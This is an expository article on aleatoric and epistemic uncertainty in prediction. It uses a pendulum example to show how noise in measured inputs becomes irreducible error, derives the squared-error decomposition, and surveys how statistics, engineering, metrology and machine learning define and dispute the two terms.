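# Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty, and How Noise in Measured Inputs Becomes Prediction Error

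## Readings, true values and prediction error

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in a prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the outcome that remains even when the forecaster uses everything available about the case. Epistemic uncertainty comes from relying on a poor model. More data of the same kind reduces only the epistemic part. Noise in measured inputs makes the distinction hard to apply. A stopwatch or a blood test gives a reading near the true value, and a model that predicts from that reading turns the small measurement error into a prediction error of a different size.

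### A pendulum and its readings

A student can measure gravity with a weight on a string. The time T that the pendulum takes to swing out and back, its period, depends on the length L of the string and on the gravitational acceleration g, the rate at which falling objects pick up speed. For small swings the relation, solved for g, is

g = 4π²L/T²

Suppose the ruler gives a length of 0.5 m, with 2% noise, and the stopwatch gives a period of 1.42 s, with 5% noise. The formula gives 39.48 × 0.5 / 2.016 = 9.79 m/s², close to the 9.8 m/s² measured over most of the Earth's surface.

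This is a simplified form of an example that Caldeira and Nord (2020), in *Deeply Uncertain*, used to compare ways of estimating uncertainty with neural networks. They chose the pendulum because any physicist can follow it and because they could add noise of a known size. They simulated many pendulums, so they had the true values as well as the readings, whereas a laboratory experiment would have given them only the readings. In their training cases, g ranged from 5 to 15 m/s² and the string was between 0.2 and 0.8 m long.

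X is the true input, here the pendulum's true length and period. W is the reading, here what the ruler and stopwatch show. U is the measurement noise, the random difference between the two, so W = X + U. Y is the outcome to predict, here g, and f is the true function that links X to Y. For the pendulum, Y = f(X) exactly, because the true length and period determine g. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, also use W = X + U for the inputs of social research, where the noise comes from sources such as subjective assessment and inaccurate accounts. There, unlike with the pendulum, some randomness in the outcome may remain even when every true input is known.

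### Error and uncertainty

"Error" and "uncertainty" mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech, but they have different meanings in metrology, the science of measurement. *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (Piano, 2026) treats the difference as fundamental. Error is the reading minus the true value. If a student reads 1.49 s when the true period is 1.42 s, the error is 0.07 s, and the formula turns the reading into an estimate of 8.89 m/s², which is 0.90 too low. But the student can't calculate either error without knowing the true period, which is what they are trying to measure.

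The student can state the uncertainty, which describes how large the error may be. It reflects what is known about the measurement, so a large uncertainty does not imply a large error. A clumsy timing can give 1.42 s by luck, and the student would still have to report an uncertainty of 5%. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), which metrologists call the GUM, gives the standard rules for reporting uncertainty.

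U covers only random error, which scatters to both sides of the true value and averages to zero over many repetitions. A ruler with a worn end instead shifts every reading in the same direction, which Piano calls systematic error. Repeating the measurement does not reduce this error, but calibrating the ruler against a standard can.

### Spread, and spread given a reading

We can't predict the exact value of U on the next timing, but we can describe how it behaves over many timings. U is a random variable, a quantity that takes different values in different cases with certain probabilities. Capital letters stand for random variables and small letters for particular values, so W is the reading in general and w is one reading, such as 1.42 s. The mean of a random variable, written E, is its average over all cases. The variance, written Var, is the average squared distance from the mean. The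 standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it has the same units as the variable.

The standard deviation of the noise, s_u, is 0.071 s for the student's stopwatch (5% of 1.42 s) and 0.01 m for the ruler. If the noise follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, about 68% of readings fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. About two-thirds of the stopwatch readings for a pendulum with a true period of 1.42 s would then fall between 1.35 and 1.49 s. A standard deviation that describes the possible values of a quantity in this way is called a standard uncertainty.

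Knowing something about a case changes both the mean and the variance. If g is spread evenly between 5 and 15 m/s² across all the simulated pendulums, its mean is 10 m/s² and its variance is 8.3, a standard deviation of 2.9 m/s². Among the pendulums whose readings were 0.5 m and 1.42 s, the values of g lie much closer together. For example, a half-metre pendulum with g = 5 would have a period of 1.99 s, and a stopwatch with 5% noise would almost never show 1.42 s for that period. The mean of g within this group is the conditional mean, m(w), and the variance within it is the conditional variance, Var(Y given W = w).

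Suppose five pendulums all have a true length of exactly 0.5 m and a measured period of 1.42 s, but their true periods are 1.32, 1.37, 1.42, 1.47 and 1.52 s. The standard deviation of these periods is 0.071 s, the same as that of the stopwatch noise. How true values really scatter around a reading depends on the whole population of pendulums and needs a separate argument. The formula gives g = 11.33, 10.52, 9.79, 9.13 and 8.54 m/s². The mean of these values is m(w) = 9.86, and their variance is 0.97, so their standard deviation is just under 1 m/s². Knowing the reading therefore reduces the variance of g from 8.3 to about 1. It can't reduce the variance further, because these five pendulums can't be told apart from their readings.

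### Models and training

A model in machine learning is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. The simplest one in Bishop's textbook chapter on linear models is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. For the pendulum it would be

h(w) = a + b × (length reading) + c × (period reading)

with three parameters a, b and c. A neural network is a longer formula of the same general sort. The networks of Caldeira and Nord had three inner layers of 100 units each, which comes to more than 20,000 parameters.

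The parameters get their values from training data, which are past cases with recorded inputs and outcomes. Caldeira and Nord used 90,000 simulated pendulums, each with a length reading, ten timings of the period, the mass, the largest angle of the swing, and the true g. Training adjusts the parameters until the predictions come close to the recorded outcomes. The network isn't given the pendulum formula and has to approximate it from the cases. For this to work on new cases, they must resemble the old ones. This is usually stated as an assumption, which Henning's *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) also makes, that all cases are drawn from one fixed joint distribution of inputs and outcomes.

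The most common measure of how close a prediction is to Y is the squared error, (Y − h(W))², where h is the trained model. Misses of the same size count equally in either direction, and a miss of 2 counts four times as much as a miss of 1. The expected squared error is the mean of the squared error over all cases, including those not in the training data.

### The two terms of the squared error

How small can the expected squared error become for a model that receives only the reading W? The answer takes a few lines of algebra. Fix one reading w, and consider all cases that share it. The prediction h(w) is then a single number, the same for every case in the group, and so is the conditional mean m(w). Add and subtract m(w) inside the error:

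Y − h(w) = (Y − m(w)) + (m(w) − h(w))

Squaring both sides gives three pieces:

(Y − h(w))² = (Y − m(w))² + 2(Y − m(w))(m(w) − h(w)) + (m(w) − h(w))²

Now take the mean over the group. The first piece becomes the mean squared distance of Y from its own group mean, which is the definition of Var(Y given W = w). The third piece is the same number for every case, so averaging leaves it as it is. In the middle piece the factor 2(m(w) − h(w)) is also constant, and it multiplies the mean of Y − m(w). That mean is zero, since the distances above the average and below it cancel. The middle piece disappears, and what remains holds for the group:

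mean squared error at w = Var(Y given W = w) + (m(w) − h(w))²

The last step is to average over all readings, each in proportion to how often it occurs:

E[(Y − h(W))²] = E[Var(Y given W)] + E[(m(W) − h(W))²]

The five pendulums confirm the formula for a single reading. The table compares three predictions of g for the reading of 0.5 m and 1.42 s, with all errors in (m/s²)².

| Prediction | Var(Y given W = w) | (m(w) − h(w))² | Mean squared error |
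|---|---|---|---|
| 9.86, the conditional mean | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 9.79, the pendulum formula applied to the reading | 0.97 | 0.005 | 0.98 |
| 10.50, a poorly trained model | 0.97 | 0.41 | 1.38 |

In the bottom row, the prediction of 10.50 misses the five true values by 0.83, 0.02, −0.71, −1.37 and −1.96, and the squares of these errors average 1.38. In the middle row, the exact law of physics, applied to the reading, does slightly worse than the group mean, because the law links g to the true period and the student has only the reading. The gap is tiny here, but it grows with the noise.

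The model h does not appear in the first term, so no choice of h can change it. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) states that no predictor of how people answer questions, "human or machine", can have an expected error below this term. University of Toronto lecture slides call it the Bayes error, and many textbooks call it irreducible error. The course notes in EPFL's *error decomposition* explain a reported test error below it as either luck on a small test set or a leak, meaning that information that should have stayed out of the model got in.

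When the first term makes up nearly all of the total, even an excellent forecast can look broken. Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, asked large pre-trained forecasting models for the hourly returns of 1,000 US stocks and got predictions that were almost flat. On the trading volume of the same stocks the flatness largely went away. Part of their explanation is the formula above. Past prices say very little about the next hour's return, so its conditional mean hardly moves, and a model with a small squared error has to stay near it. (The forecasts also ranked the stocks badly against each other, which Wan and colleagues trace to a separate cause.)

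The second term measures how far the model lies from the conditional mean, so a better model can shrink it. This error has two parts. The three-parameter model above is a flat plane, but g falls along a curve as the period grows, so even training on a million pendulums would leave a gap that only a more flexible formula could close. A large neural network can follow the curve, but if it were trained on a few dozen pendulums, its predictions would depend heavily on which ones were in the sample. Training on more pendulums reduces this dependence. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) calls these two parts squared bias, the systematic error across training samples, and variance, the change in the fitted predictions from one training sample to another.

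The limit set by the first term applies only to models that use W alone. In the pendulum example, the whole 0.97 comes from measurement noise, because the law fixes g once the true length and period are given. Perfect instruments would reduce it to zero, and even taking ten timings instead of one would lower it. Yan and Rahal make the same point about predicting people's lives, insisting that a claim that some error is irreducible always depends on the information available.

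The clean split also depends on using squared error. *Model validation in machine learning* calls the additive form specific to squared loss. *Bias-variance decompositions* (2025) limits it to a somewhat wider family of error measures, the Bregman divergences, of which squared error is the most familiar. Absolute error, |Y − h(W)|, is not in this family, and the middle term need not vanish when it is used.

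Outside a simulation, we see only the sum of the two terms. A test error of 1.38 could be 0.97 from noise and 0.41 from bad modelling, as in the table, or it could come almost entirely from one of them, and we can't tell which from the total alone. The following sections explain what each term is and how to compute it.

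## What aleatoric and epistemic mean

Machine-learning researchers usually call the first term of the squared error aleatoric and the second epistemic. Philosophers and engineers used the two words earlier, not always in the same way. The differences in meaning hardly matter for dice, but for a noisy stopwatch, which word applies depends on the definition used.

### Chance and degree of belief

"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. An aleatoric probability is a frequency, like the share of sixes in a long run of rolls, and an epistemic probability is a degree of belief, like a juror's confidence that the accused is guilty. In *The Emergence of Probability* (1975), the philosopher Ian Hacking asked why the word "probability" has both senses, and he looked for the answer in the concept's origin. The book's second chapter,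 *Duality* (2006 edition), places that origin in the decade around 1660. Christiaan Huygens published the first textbook on probability in 1657, and at about the same time Leibniz, then a law student, thought of applying numerical probabilities to legal problems. Critics have since found similar ideas about evidence in much older works on rhetoric and divination, but Daston points out in *The History of Emergences* (2007) that even they have largely kept Hacking's way of posing the question.

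Hacking compared probability to Janus, the Roman god with two faces. According to Understanding Uncertainty's *Two faces of probability*, he named the faces "aleatoric" and "epistemological". The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had already proposed the labels probability₁ and probability₂, which did not catch on. People switch between the two senses without noticing. A "70% chance of rain" may mean that the forecasters are 70% sure of rain, or that it rained on 70% of similar days in the past. Both senses follow the same rules of calculation, so the confusion rarely shows up in the arithmetic.

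The distinction shows up in an example from the mathematician Laplace. Someone hands a gambler a coin and says that it is biased, but not which way. The gambler's degree of belief in heads is ½, because there is no reason to favour either side. The coin's own probability of landing heads is unknown, but it can't be ½, because the coin is biased.

### From earthquakes to neural networks

Engineers adopted the terms "aleatory" and "epistemic" because they had to report how far a risk estimate could be trusted. Specialists in earthquake hazard have used the distinction widely since the 1980s, according to the abstract of *Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses*. In the late 1980s, two large studies estimated how often strong shaking would hit nuclear sites in the eastern United States. Their average results differed significantly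 for most sites, and nobody could fully explain why. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and two other sponsors then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published its guidance in 1997. The committee preferred "aleatory" and "epistemic" because each has only one meaning, whereas "uncertainty", which engineers had often used for the epistemic kind, has several.

An example from SSHAC's guidance contains both kinds of uncertainty. An event occurs at random, at an average rate the experts do not know. They assign a probability of 0.4 to a rate of one event per 100 years and 0.6 to one per 1,000 years. If the rate is λ, the chance of no event in t years is e^(−λt), so over 50 years it is 0.61 at the higher rate and 0.95 at the lower one. Even an expert who knew the rate could not tell whether the event would happen, and this uncertainty is aleatory. The uncertainty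 about which rate is right is epistemic. Weighting the two chances gives a single number, 0.4 × 0.61 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.81, but this average does not show how far apart the two chances are.

SSHAC imagined having thousands of years of earthquake records for a site. Epistemic uncertainty would then shrink almost to nothing, but the strongest shaking in the following year would still be a matter of chance. Yet the committee also called the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty "somewhat arbitrary". In the National Research Council's *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a panel that reviewed SSHAC's guidance gave an example. One analyst assumes that earthquakes strike at random anywhere in a region. Another assumes that the region has faults whose number, positions and sizes are unknown. Both are about equally unsure about future earthquakes, but the second analyst reports far more epistemic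 uncertainty.

Machine learning adopted the two terms later. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) finds them in a few papers from 2012 onwards and dates their popularity to work from 2016 and 2017. That work includes *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, in which Kendall and Gal (2017) built neural networks that label the objects in an image or estimate their distance, and also estimate both kinds of uncertainty. By 2024, researchers were posting a preprint with the two words in its title or abstract nearly every day, according to *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts).

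### Source and reducibility

Most of these papers combine two definitions. The first is based on where the uncertainty comes from. It is aleatoric if it comes from the process being predicted and epistemic if it comes from the person or model trying to predict it. Under the second definition, uncertainty is epistemic if more data would remove it and aleatoric if not.

Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, first define the two kinds of uncertainty by source. Aleatory uncertainty belongs to the structure that the engineer studies, for example to its varying materials and loads, and epistemic uncertainty belongs to the engineer. They add that only epistemic uncertainty can be reduced. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether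 the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A person who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary settles only the second. They move from a definition by source to one by reducibility with the phrase "in other words". Kendall and Gal define aleatoric uncertainty by its source, as noise in the observations, but epistemic uncertainty by its reducibility, as whatever "can be explained away given enough data".

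With dice, the two definitions agree. Suppose a die is loaded to show a six a quarter of the time, and the player knows this. The player's doubt about the next roll comes from the die, and a million more rolls would not reduce it, so it is aleatoric under both definitions. Now suppose the player knows only that the die shows a six either one time in twelve or five times in twelve, and thinks both equally likely. The player's probability of a six on the next roll is again ¼. But the doubt about which die it is comes from missing knowledge, and data removes it, so it is epistemic under both definitions. In 100 rolls the first die would show about 8 sixes and the second about 42, so after that only the doubt about the roll itself is left.

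The source and reducibility definitions can give different answers for a coin that someone has already tossed and covered with a hand. By source, the uncertainty changed from aleatoric to epistemic when the coin landed, because no chance was left in the process. A *Royal Society Open Science* article quoted in *Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2019) draws a similar line, linking aleatory uncertainty mainly to future events. By reducibility, the answer depends on which data count. Another thousand tosses of the same coin would reveal nothing about this one, which would make the uncertainty aleatoric, but lifting the hand would remove it, which would make it epistemic.

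The National Research Council panel used this coin to argue that the label should not affect a bet, because a rational person would accept the same odds before the toss as after it. But the label matters to someone who can delay the decision and learn more. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the machine learning examples of a classifier that may decline to answer and a system that picks which cases to learn from next.

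*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the formula machine-learning researchers normally use to measure epistemic uncertainty can conflict with the rule that epistemic uncertainty vanishes with more training data. Its example has a hidden fair coin and two kinds of case. In the first kind, the outcome is a fresh coin flip unrelated to the hidden coin. In the second, the outcome is whatever the hidden coin shows. A model trained only on the first kind stays completely unsure about the second, however many training cases it gets, but a single example of the second kind would give it the answer. The formula counts all of this uncertainty as epistemic, while the rule counts none of it. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both, and that reducibility makes sense only relative to an acquisition class, the set of ways of gathering more data that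 one allows.

### Risk, Type A and systematic error

Economics has a pair of terms that looks similar. Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) reserved "risk" for cases with measurable probabilities and "uncertainty" for cases without them. Caldeira and Nord treat this pair, as decision analysts use it, as the same as aleatoric and epistemic, but the match is loose. When a dealer puts a card from a shuffled pack face down on the table, the chance that it is the ace of spades is exactly 1 in 52, so a bet on it is a risk in Knight's sense. The uncertainty is still epistemic, because the card is already fixed and the bettor doesn't know which one it is.

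The GUM, JCGM's guide to reporting measurement uncertainty, has Type A and Type B. A Type A evaluation uses statistics on repeated measurements. Suppose a student times the same pendulum five times and reads 1.33, 1.38, 1.41, 1.46 and 1.52 s. The mean is 1.42 s. The standard deviation comes from the formula that Piano gives for n readings x₁ to xₙ with mean x̄:

s = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) )

The squared distances add up to 0.0214, which gives a standard deviation of 0.073 s. A Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as a calibration certificate, the manufacturer's specifications or expert judgement. If the stopwatch's data sheet lists 5% noise, the student can multiply 1.42 s by 0.05 to get 0.071 s without repeating the measurement.

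Both figures describe the same jitter in the same stopwatch. Type A and Type B therefore classify methods of evaluating uncertainty, not kinds of uncertainty, and neither corresponds to aleatoric or epistemic. Writers often shorten the terms to "Type A uncertainty" and "Type B uncertainty", as Piano does and as Caldeira and Nord do, which makes them easy to mistake for kinds of uncertainty.

Physicists have a further pair, statistical and systematic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give "statistical" as another name for aleatoric and "systematic" as another name for epistemic. Caldeira and Nord, who found no agreed definition among physicists, follow the GUM's types instead. They call an uncertainty statistical if it shows up as scatter in repeated measurements, and systematic if someone has to work it out in another way. It remains a spread of possible values, so it doesn't include the constant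 shift of a worn ruler, which the experimenter should correct first. With these definitions they cross the two pairs, using their simulated pendulums as examples:

| | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Noise in the ten timings of the period | (none) |
| Systematic | Noise in the single length measurement | Predictions far from the training data |

The two kinds of aleatoric noise differ in what the network can learn about them from its inputs. It gets ten timings of each pendulum, so it can estimate from their scatter how noisy the stopwatch was for that pendulum. It gets only one length per pendulum, so it can learn only from the training cases as a whole that lengths are typically off by 2%. The lower right cell is about uncertainty in the model itself, as with a pendulum at g = 20 m/s², which would lie well outside the range on which the networks trained.

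The cell is empty because Caldeira and Nord define only repeated measurements as statistical. But their estimate of epistemic uncertainty is also a standard deviation over repeats, in this case ten predictions for the same pendulum. The predictions come from separately trained networks in one of their methods and from random variations of a single trained network in the other two.

Translating "statistical" as "aleatoric" also reverses the expected effect of more data. Physicists expect more data to shrink statistical uncertainty but not systematic uncertainty, while machine-learning researchers expect it to shrink epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Their expectations differ because physicists mean more timings of the same pendulum, while machine-learning researchers mean more pendulums to train on.

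### Where sensor noise belongs

Caldeira and Nord class detector noise as aleatoric and say that neither a better model nor more training data can reduce it. There is a good case for this. The jitter of a stopwatch varies from reading to reading much as dice rolls do. Even a forecaster who knew the pendulum law exactly could not tell apart the five pendulums with the same reading, because the jitter would remain.

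One can argue that the uncertainty is epistemic, as with the covered coin. By the time the student reads the stopwatch, the random part is over and the pendulum has a definite period, which the student just doesn't know. Metrologists think of uncertainty in this way too. In Piano's account, they define it by the values that one could reasonably attribute to the quantity, given the measurement. The student can also reduce the uncertainty, since the average of ten timings has a standard deviation of only 0.071/√10 = 0.022 s. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, so by their definition it is epistemic for a student who has time to measure nine more swings.

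The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives the example of a detector that sometimes raises a false alarm. Whether it raises one on a given day is random, even for an operator who knows exactly how often it happens. But the operator can replace the detector with a more reliable one, whereas nobody can make a die more predictable and keep it fair.

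Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *JUCAL* that some aspects of data collection fit neither class well. They also describe a case in which adding an input reduces aleatoric uncertainty. A model that predicts from price and floor area whether a house will sell within a month is often wrong, because some similar houses sell in that time and others don't. Adding the location explains much of the difference. Hüllermeier and Waegeman say that such an addition changes the learning problem itself, since the model now predicts from different inputs. Using ten timings instead of one is the same kind of change.

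This suggests fixing the inputs before classifying any uncertainty. SSHAC did something similar when it defined aleatory uncertainty as what remains, for a given model, once experts have confirmed the model and know its parameters. In prediction, aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in the outcome that remains, given the available inputs, when the model is fully known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model or its parameters. For a student with one timing from one stopwatch, the noise is then aleatoric, even though a second timing would reduce it. The definition doesn't imply that the noise is random in some deeper sense, but it separates the decision to train on more pendulums from the decision to buy a better stopwatch.

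Uncertainty about the size of the noise is epistemic. If the student has no data sheet and can't say whether the stopwatch is off by 2% or by 5%, then s_u is an unknown parameter. Timing one pendulum a hundred times would nearly remove that uncertainty, but the next single reading would be just as noisy as before.

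## Is aleatoric uncertainty really irreducible?

The jitter of a stopwatch can thus be aleatoric and still reducible, yet many writers, including Hüllermeier and Waegeman, and Li and colleagues, call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible. The oldest objection to calling it that comes from physics and applies to dice as well as stopwatches.

### Laplace's demon

Laplace imagined a being, now called Laplace's demon, that knows the position and motion of every particle and can carry out any calculation. *Aleatoric Uncertainty Is A Skill Issue*, a 2026 post on the internet forum LessWrong, uses this demon to challenge the usual examples of aleatoric uncertainty, such as coin flips, dice, turbulent air and the thermal noise in sensors.

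1. Classical physics governs all these systems, and its laws are deterministic, so the present state fixes every later one.
2. A being that knew the present state exactly, and could calculate without limit, would therefore predict every outcome.
3. If some knowledge would remove an uncertainty, that uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, and so it is epistemic.

It follows that nothing outside quantum physics is aleatoric. Whether the uncertainty in quantum measurements is aleatoric depends on how one interprets the theory. In the Copenhagen interpretation, the result of a measurement is truly random. In the many-worlds interpretation, every result happens, each in its own branch of the universe, and observers only lack knowledge of which branch they are in. In Bohmian mechanics, particles have definite positions that nobody knows, so the uncertainty is again epistemic.

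The post is half a joke, and the forum's moderators delisted it because a language model had drafted the text, but serious people hold the same view. SSHAC, the committee that told earthquake analysts to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, also wrote that leading thinkers on the subject recognise only one kind, which comes from lack of knowledge. The National Research Council panel quoted this passage and concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is epistemic.

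Several readers of the post disputed the second premise. Gases magnify tiny disturbances so quickly that quantum randomness may affect everyday events, perhaps even a coin toss. A real predictor also has to measure and compute with physical equipment, and no equipment could do what the demon does. A determinist can accept all this, except perhaps the point about quantum randomness, because the argument is about what can be known in principle.

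The third premise is the weaker one because it leaves out whose knowledge counts. Uncertainty depends on who is predicting and what information they have. The first term of the squared error, E[Var(Y given W)], has a value only once W is specified. Whether or not the universe is deterministic, the variance of g is zero for the demon, who knows every pendulum's true period, and 0.97 for the student, who can't tell the five pendulums apart.

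There are steps between the student and the demon. Suppose a friend who knows the true periods tells the student only whether the period is shorter than 1.42 s. If it is, g is 11.33 or 10.52, with a variance of 0.16. If it is not, g is 9.79, 9.13 or 8.54, with a variance of 0.26. Two of the five pendulums are in the faster group and three in the slower one, so the average variance after the hint is 0.4 × 0.16 + 0.6 × 0.26 = 0.22. The hint has removed the other 0.75, which was the variance between the means of the two groups. For any extra information Z, the general rule is

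Var(Y given W) = E[Var(Y given W and Z)] + Var(E[Y given W and Z])

where the outer mean and variance run over the values of Z among cases with the same reading. The last term cannot be negative, so on average extra information never increases the variance. The demon simply has enough of it to bring the variance down to zero.

Determinism therefore rules out "aleatoric" as a claim about chance in nature, but it doesn't affect the definition based on available inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman allow for this when they write that no additional information can reduce the uncertainty of a coin flip, "except Laplace's demon". The post still describes the label as useful in engineering. Its author would not try to remove by learning the thermal noise in a LIDAR, a sensor that measures distance with a laser, and proposes to call such noise "uncertainty I'm choosing to treat as irreducible at this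 level of description". The remaining complaint is about honesty, because the label lets a team stop working on an error that may come from a gap in its model.

### The modeller's choice

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who write about the safety of structures, explicitly make this choice part of the definition. They call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it and aleatory if not, and engineers with different models may see different ways. The same uncertainty can therefore be aleatory in one analysis and epistemic in another, and the two words are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis". *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) applies this to the coin. The uncertainty about the toss is epistemic in a physics model that calculates the result from the initial conditions, though in most other settings it is more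 natural to call it aleatory.

Uncertainty can also switch between aleatoric and epistemic while the model stays the same. The ICLR Blogposts article illustrates this with a chatbot, adapting an argument of Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen about engineers who gather information in stages. If a user's question leaves several answers open, even a perfect model would be unsure given that message alone, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask a follow-up question, which makes the uncertainty epistemic. Once the chatbot stops asking, the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric again, until it has another question to ask. The prediction problem stays the same throughout, because the chatbot's input was always a text of any length and only the particular text has changed. Adding a column to a table, by contrast, would change the problem.

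Researchers also disagree about how to classify the error from a model that is too simple. Suppose we use a straight line to predict g from the perfectly measured period of a half-metre pendulum, with g spread evenly between 5 and 15 m/s². Even the best line has a mean squared error of about 0.36, because the true relation is a curve. Some define aleatoric uncertainty as the error that the best model of the chosen type keeps even with unlimited data, which makes this error aleatoric. Others define it as the spread of the outcome at each input. That spread is zero here, so the error is epistemic, and a more flexible model removes it. The second usage fits the definition of aleatoric uncertainty as the spread that remains when the model is fully known.

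Li and colleagues take the opposite position from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, treating aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure. They are right about populations. If the strengths of a factory's beams vary, testing a thousand beams gives a better estimate of the variation but does not make the beams more alike. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen are right about a particular beam, because an engineer can load it before installing it and learn something about its strength.

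Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen think the label matters even though the modeller chooses it, because engineers can use it to see where further study could help. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) works through a choice between three protection systems, in which the load is aleatory, while the strengths of the systems and a parameter of the load's distribution are epistemic. According to the paper, there is no point in calculating how sensitive the result is to the load itself, since nobody can learn the load in advance.

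Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen give more weight to another consequence, that shared ignorance makes random events dependent. SSHAC's event with an unknown rate shows how. The experts weighted the two possible rates 0.4 and 0.6, which puts the chance of at least one event in 50 years at 39% or 5%, and at 19% on average. What is the chance of an event in both halves of a century? An analyst who treats the rate as aleatory, as if nature drew a new one for each half, multiplies 0.187 by itself and gets 3.5%. But if there is one fixed rate that nobody knows, the two halves share it, and the chance is

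0.4 × 0.393² + 0.6 × 0.049² = 0.063

or 6.3%, nearly twice as much. An event in the first half is evidence for the higher rate, and it raises the chance of another in the second half from 19% to 34%. A plant with two safety systems has the same problem if both depend on one poorly known quantity.

The label can also change a decision without changing any average. The analyst who treats the rate as epistemic reports two possible chances for the next 50 years, 39% with weight 0.4 and 5% with weight 0.6, so the median is 5%. The analyst who treats it as aleatory reports only their average, 19%. A regulator who accepts sites with a median chance below 10% would therefore accept the site under the epistemic label and reject it under the aleatory one. The National Research Council panel criticised the use of medians in earthquake safety for this reason. It recommended relying on the average alone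 when little new information is likely to arrive during the life of a building. Otherwise, possible changes in the average matter too, because strengthening a finished building is expensive, while learning that it is safer than necessary brings only a modest gain.

Some engineers use different mathematics for the two kinds of uncertainty. *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* describes an emerging consensus in engineering that probability suits aleatory uncertainty, while epistemic uncertainty may need another method. Li and colleagues calculate that a structure with a mean strength of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, under a load with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, fails with a probability of 0.27%. If an engineer knows only that the mean strength lies between 45 and 55, the failure probability lies between 0.06% and 1.0%. An engineer willing to give 45 and 55 equal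 odds can report the average of the two failure probabilities, 0.54%. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* argues that probability can be used for both kinds, since it can express a degree of belief.

### Where the next observation comes from

Young accepts that the model is settled and asks what "more data" means. In the hidden-coin example, let J be what the coin shows, 0 or 1. Let x be 0 for cases unrelated to the coin and 1 for cases whose outcome is J. All the training cases have x = 0, and the task is to predict the outcome at x = 1.

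The uncertainty about that outcome is one bit, as for any fair coin toss. Anyone who knew J would have no uncertainty, so the aleatoric part is zero. The usual measure of the epistemic part is the mutual information between J and the outcome, which is how much learning J would reduce the uncertainty. Here it is one bit, and training cases never reduce it, because any list of outcomes at x = 0 is equally probable whether J is 0 or 1.

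Young's theorem, that epistemic uncertainty cannot be both the mutual information and the part that vanishes with more training data, now follows. More data does not remove the bit, so by the second definition it would have to be aleatoric, but the aleatoric part is zero.

Weaker versions of this extreme example behave in much the same way. Suppose the outcome at x = 1 matches J only 90% of the time. Then 0.47 of the one bit is aleatoric and 0.53 is epistemic. Training cases at x = 0 still remove none of the uncertainty, whereas ten observations at x = 1 leave less than 0.01 bits of the epistemic part, by Young's upper bound. Now suppose one training case in 10,000 has x = 1. Training data eventually removes the epistemic part, but after 7,800 cases at least a quarter of the 0.53 bits remains. A rare kind of case can therefore look unlearnable with an ordinary amount of training data.

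Young concludes that the two classes should be three:

- **Aleatoric** uncertainty remains even for someone who knows J.
- **Sample-reducible** epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data of the same kind.
- **Mechanism-reducible** epistemic uncertainty shrinks only if the data come from somewhere else.

If a network is trained on a few dozen pendulums with g between 5 and 15 m/s², more samples from that range could remove much of its error there. To predict a pendulum at 20 m/s², the network mostly needs data from pendulums in stronger gravity, and another million from the old range may do little. Whether an error counts as reducible therefore depends on the acquisition class, meaning the kinds of new data we allow ourselves to collect.

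More data can even turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. Young gives an example with two independent fair bits, J and the outcome Y. Learning J would not help predict Y, so the one bit of uncertainty about Y is entirely aleatoric. A sensor then reports whether J and Y are equal. The forecaster still can't predict Y better than chance, but could now work it out by learning J. The total uncertainty is still one bit, but all of it is now epistemic.

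Few researchers would defend the literal claim that training data removes all epistemic uncertainty. Most would say that some data could, in principle, reduce it. Young answers that this gives up the textbook definition, because "some data" means choosing an acquisition class. If the class has no limits, defining epistemic uncertainty by reducibility is the same as defining it by mutual information. Young adds that the narrow version, which considers only more training data, persists in practice. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more cases of the usual kind. Researchers also test new measures of epistemic uncertainty by checking that they shrink as the training set grows, and at least one widely used method builds this shrinkage into its formula.

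This reply is convincing against those practices, but Young's aleatoric part is whatever uncertainty remains for someone who knows J, and the modeller still decides what J contains. If J included the starting position and spin of each coin tossed at x = 0, a determinist could call the uncertainty in those tosses epistemic as well. Young's classes therefore depend on a model in the way Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen describe. If J contained everything the demon knows, they would lead back to the forum post's conclusion.

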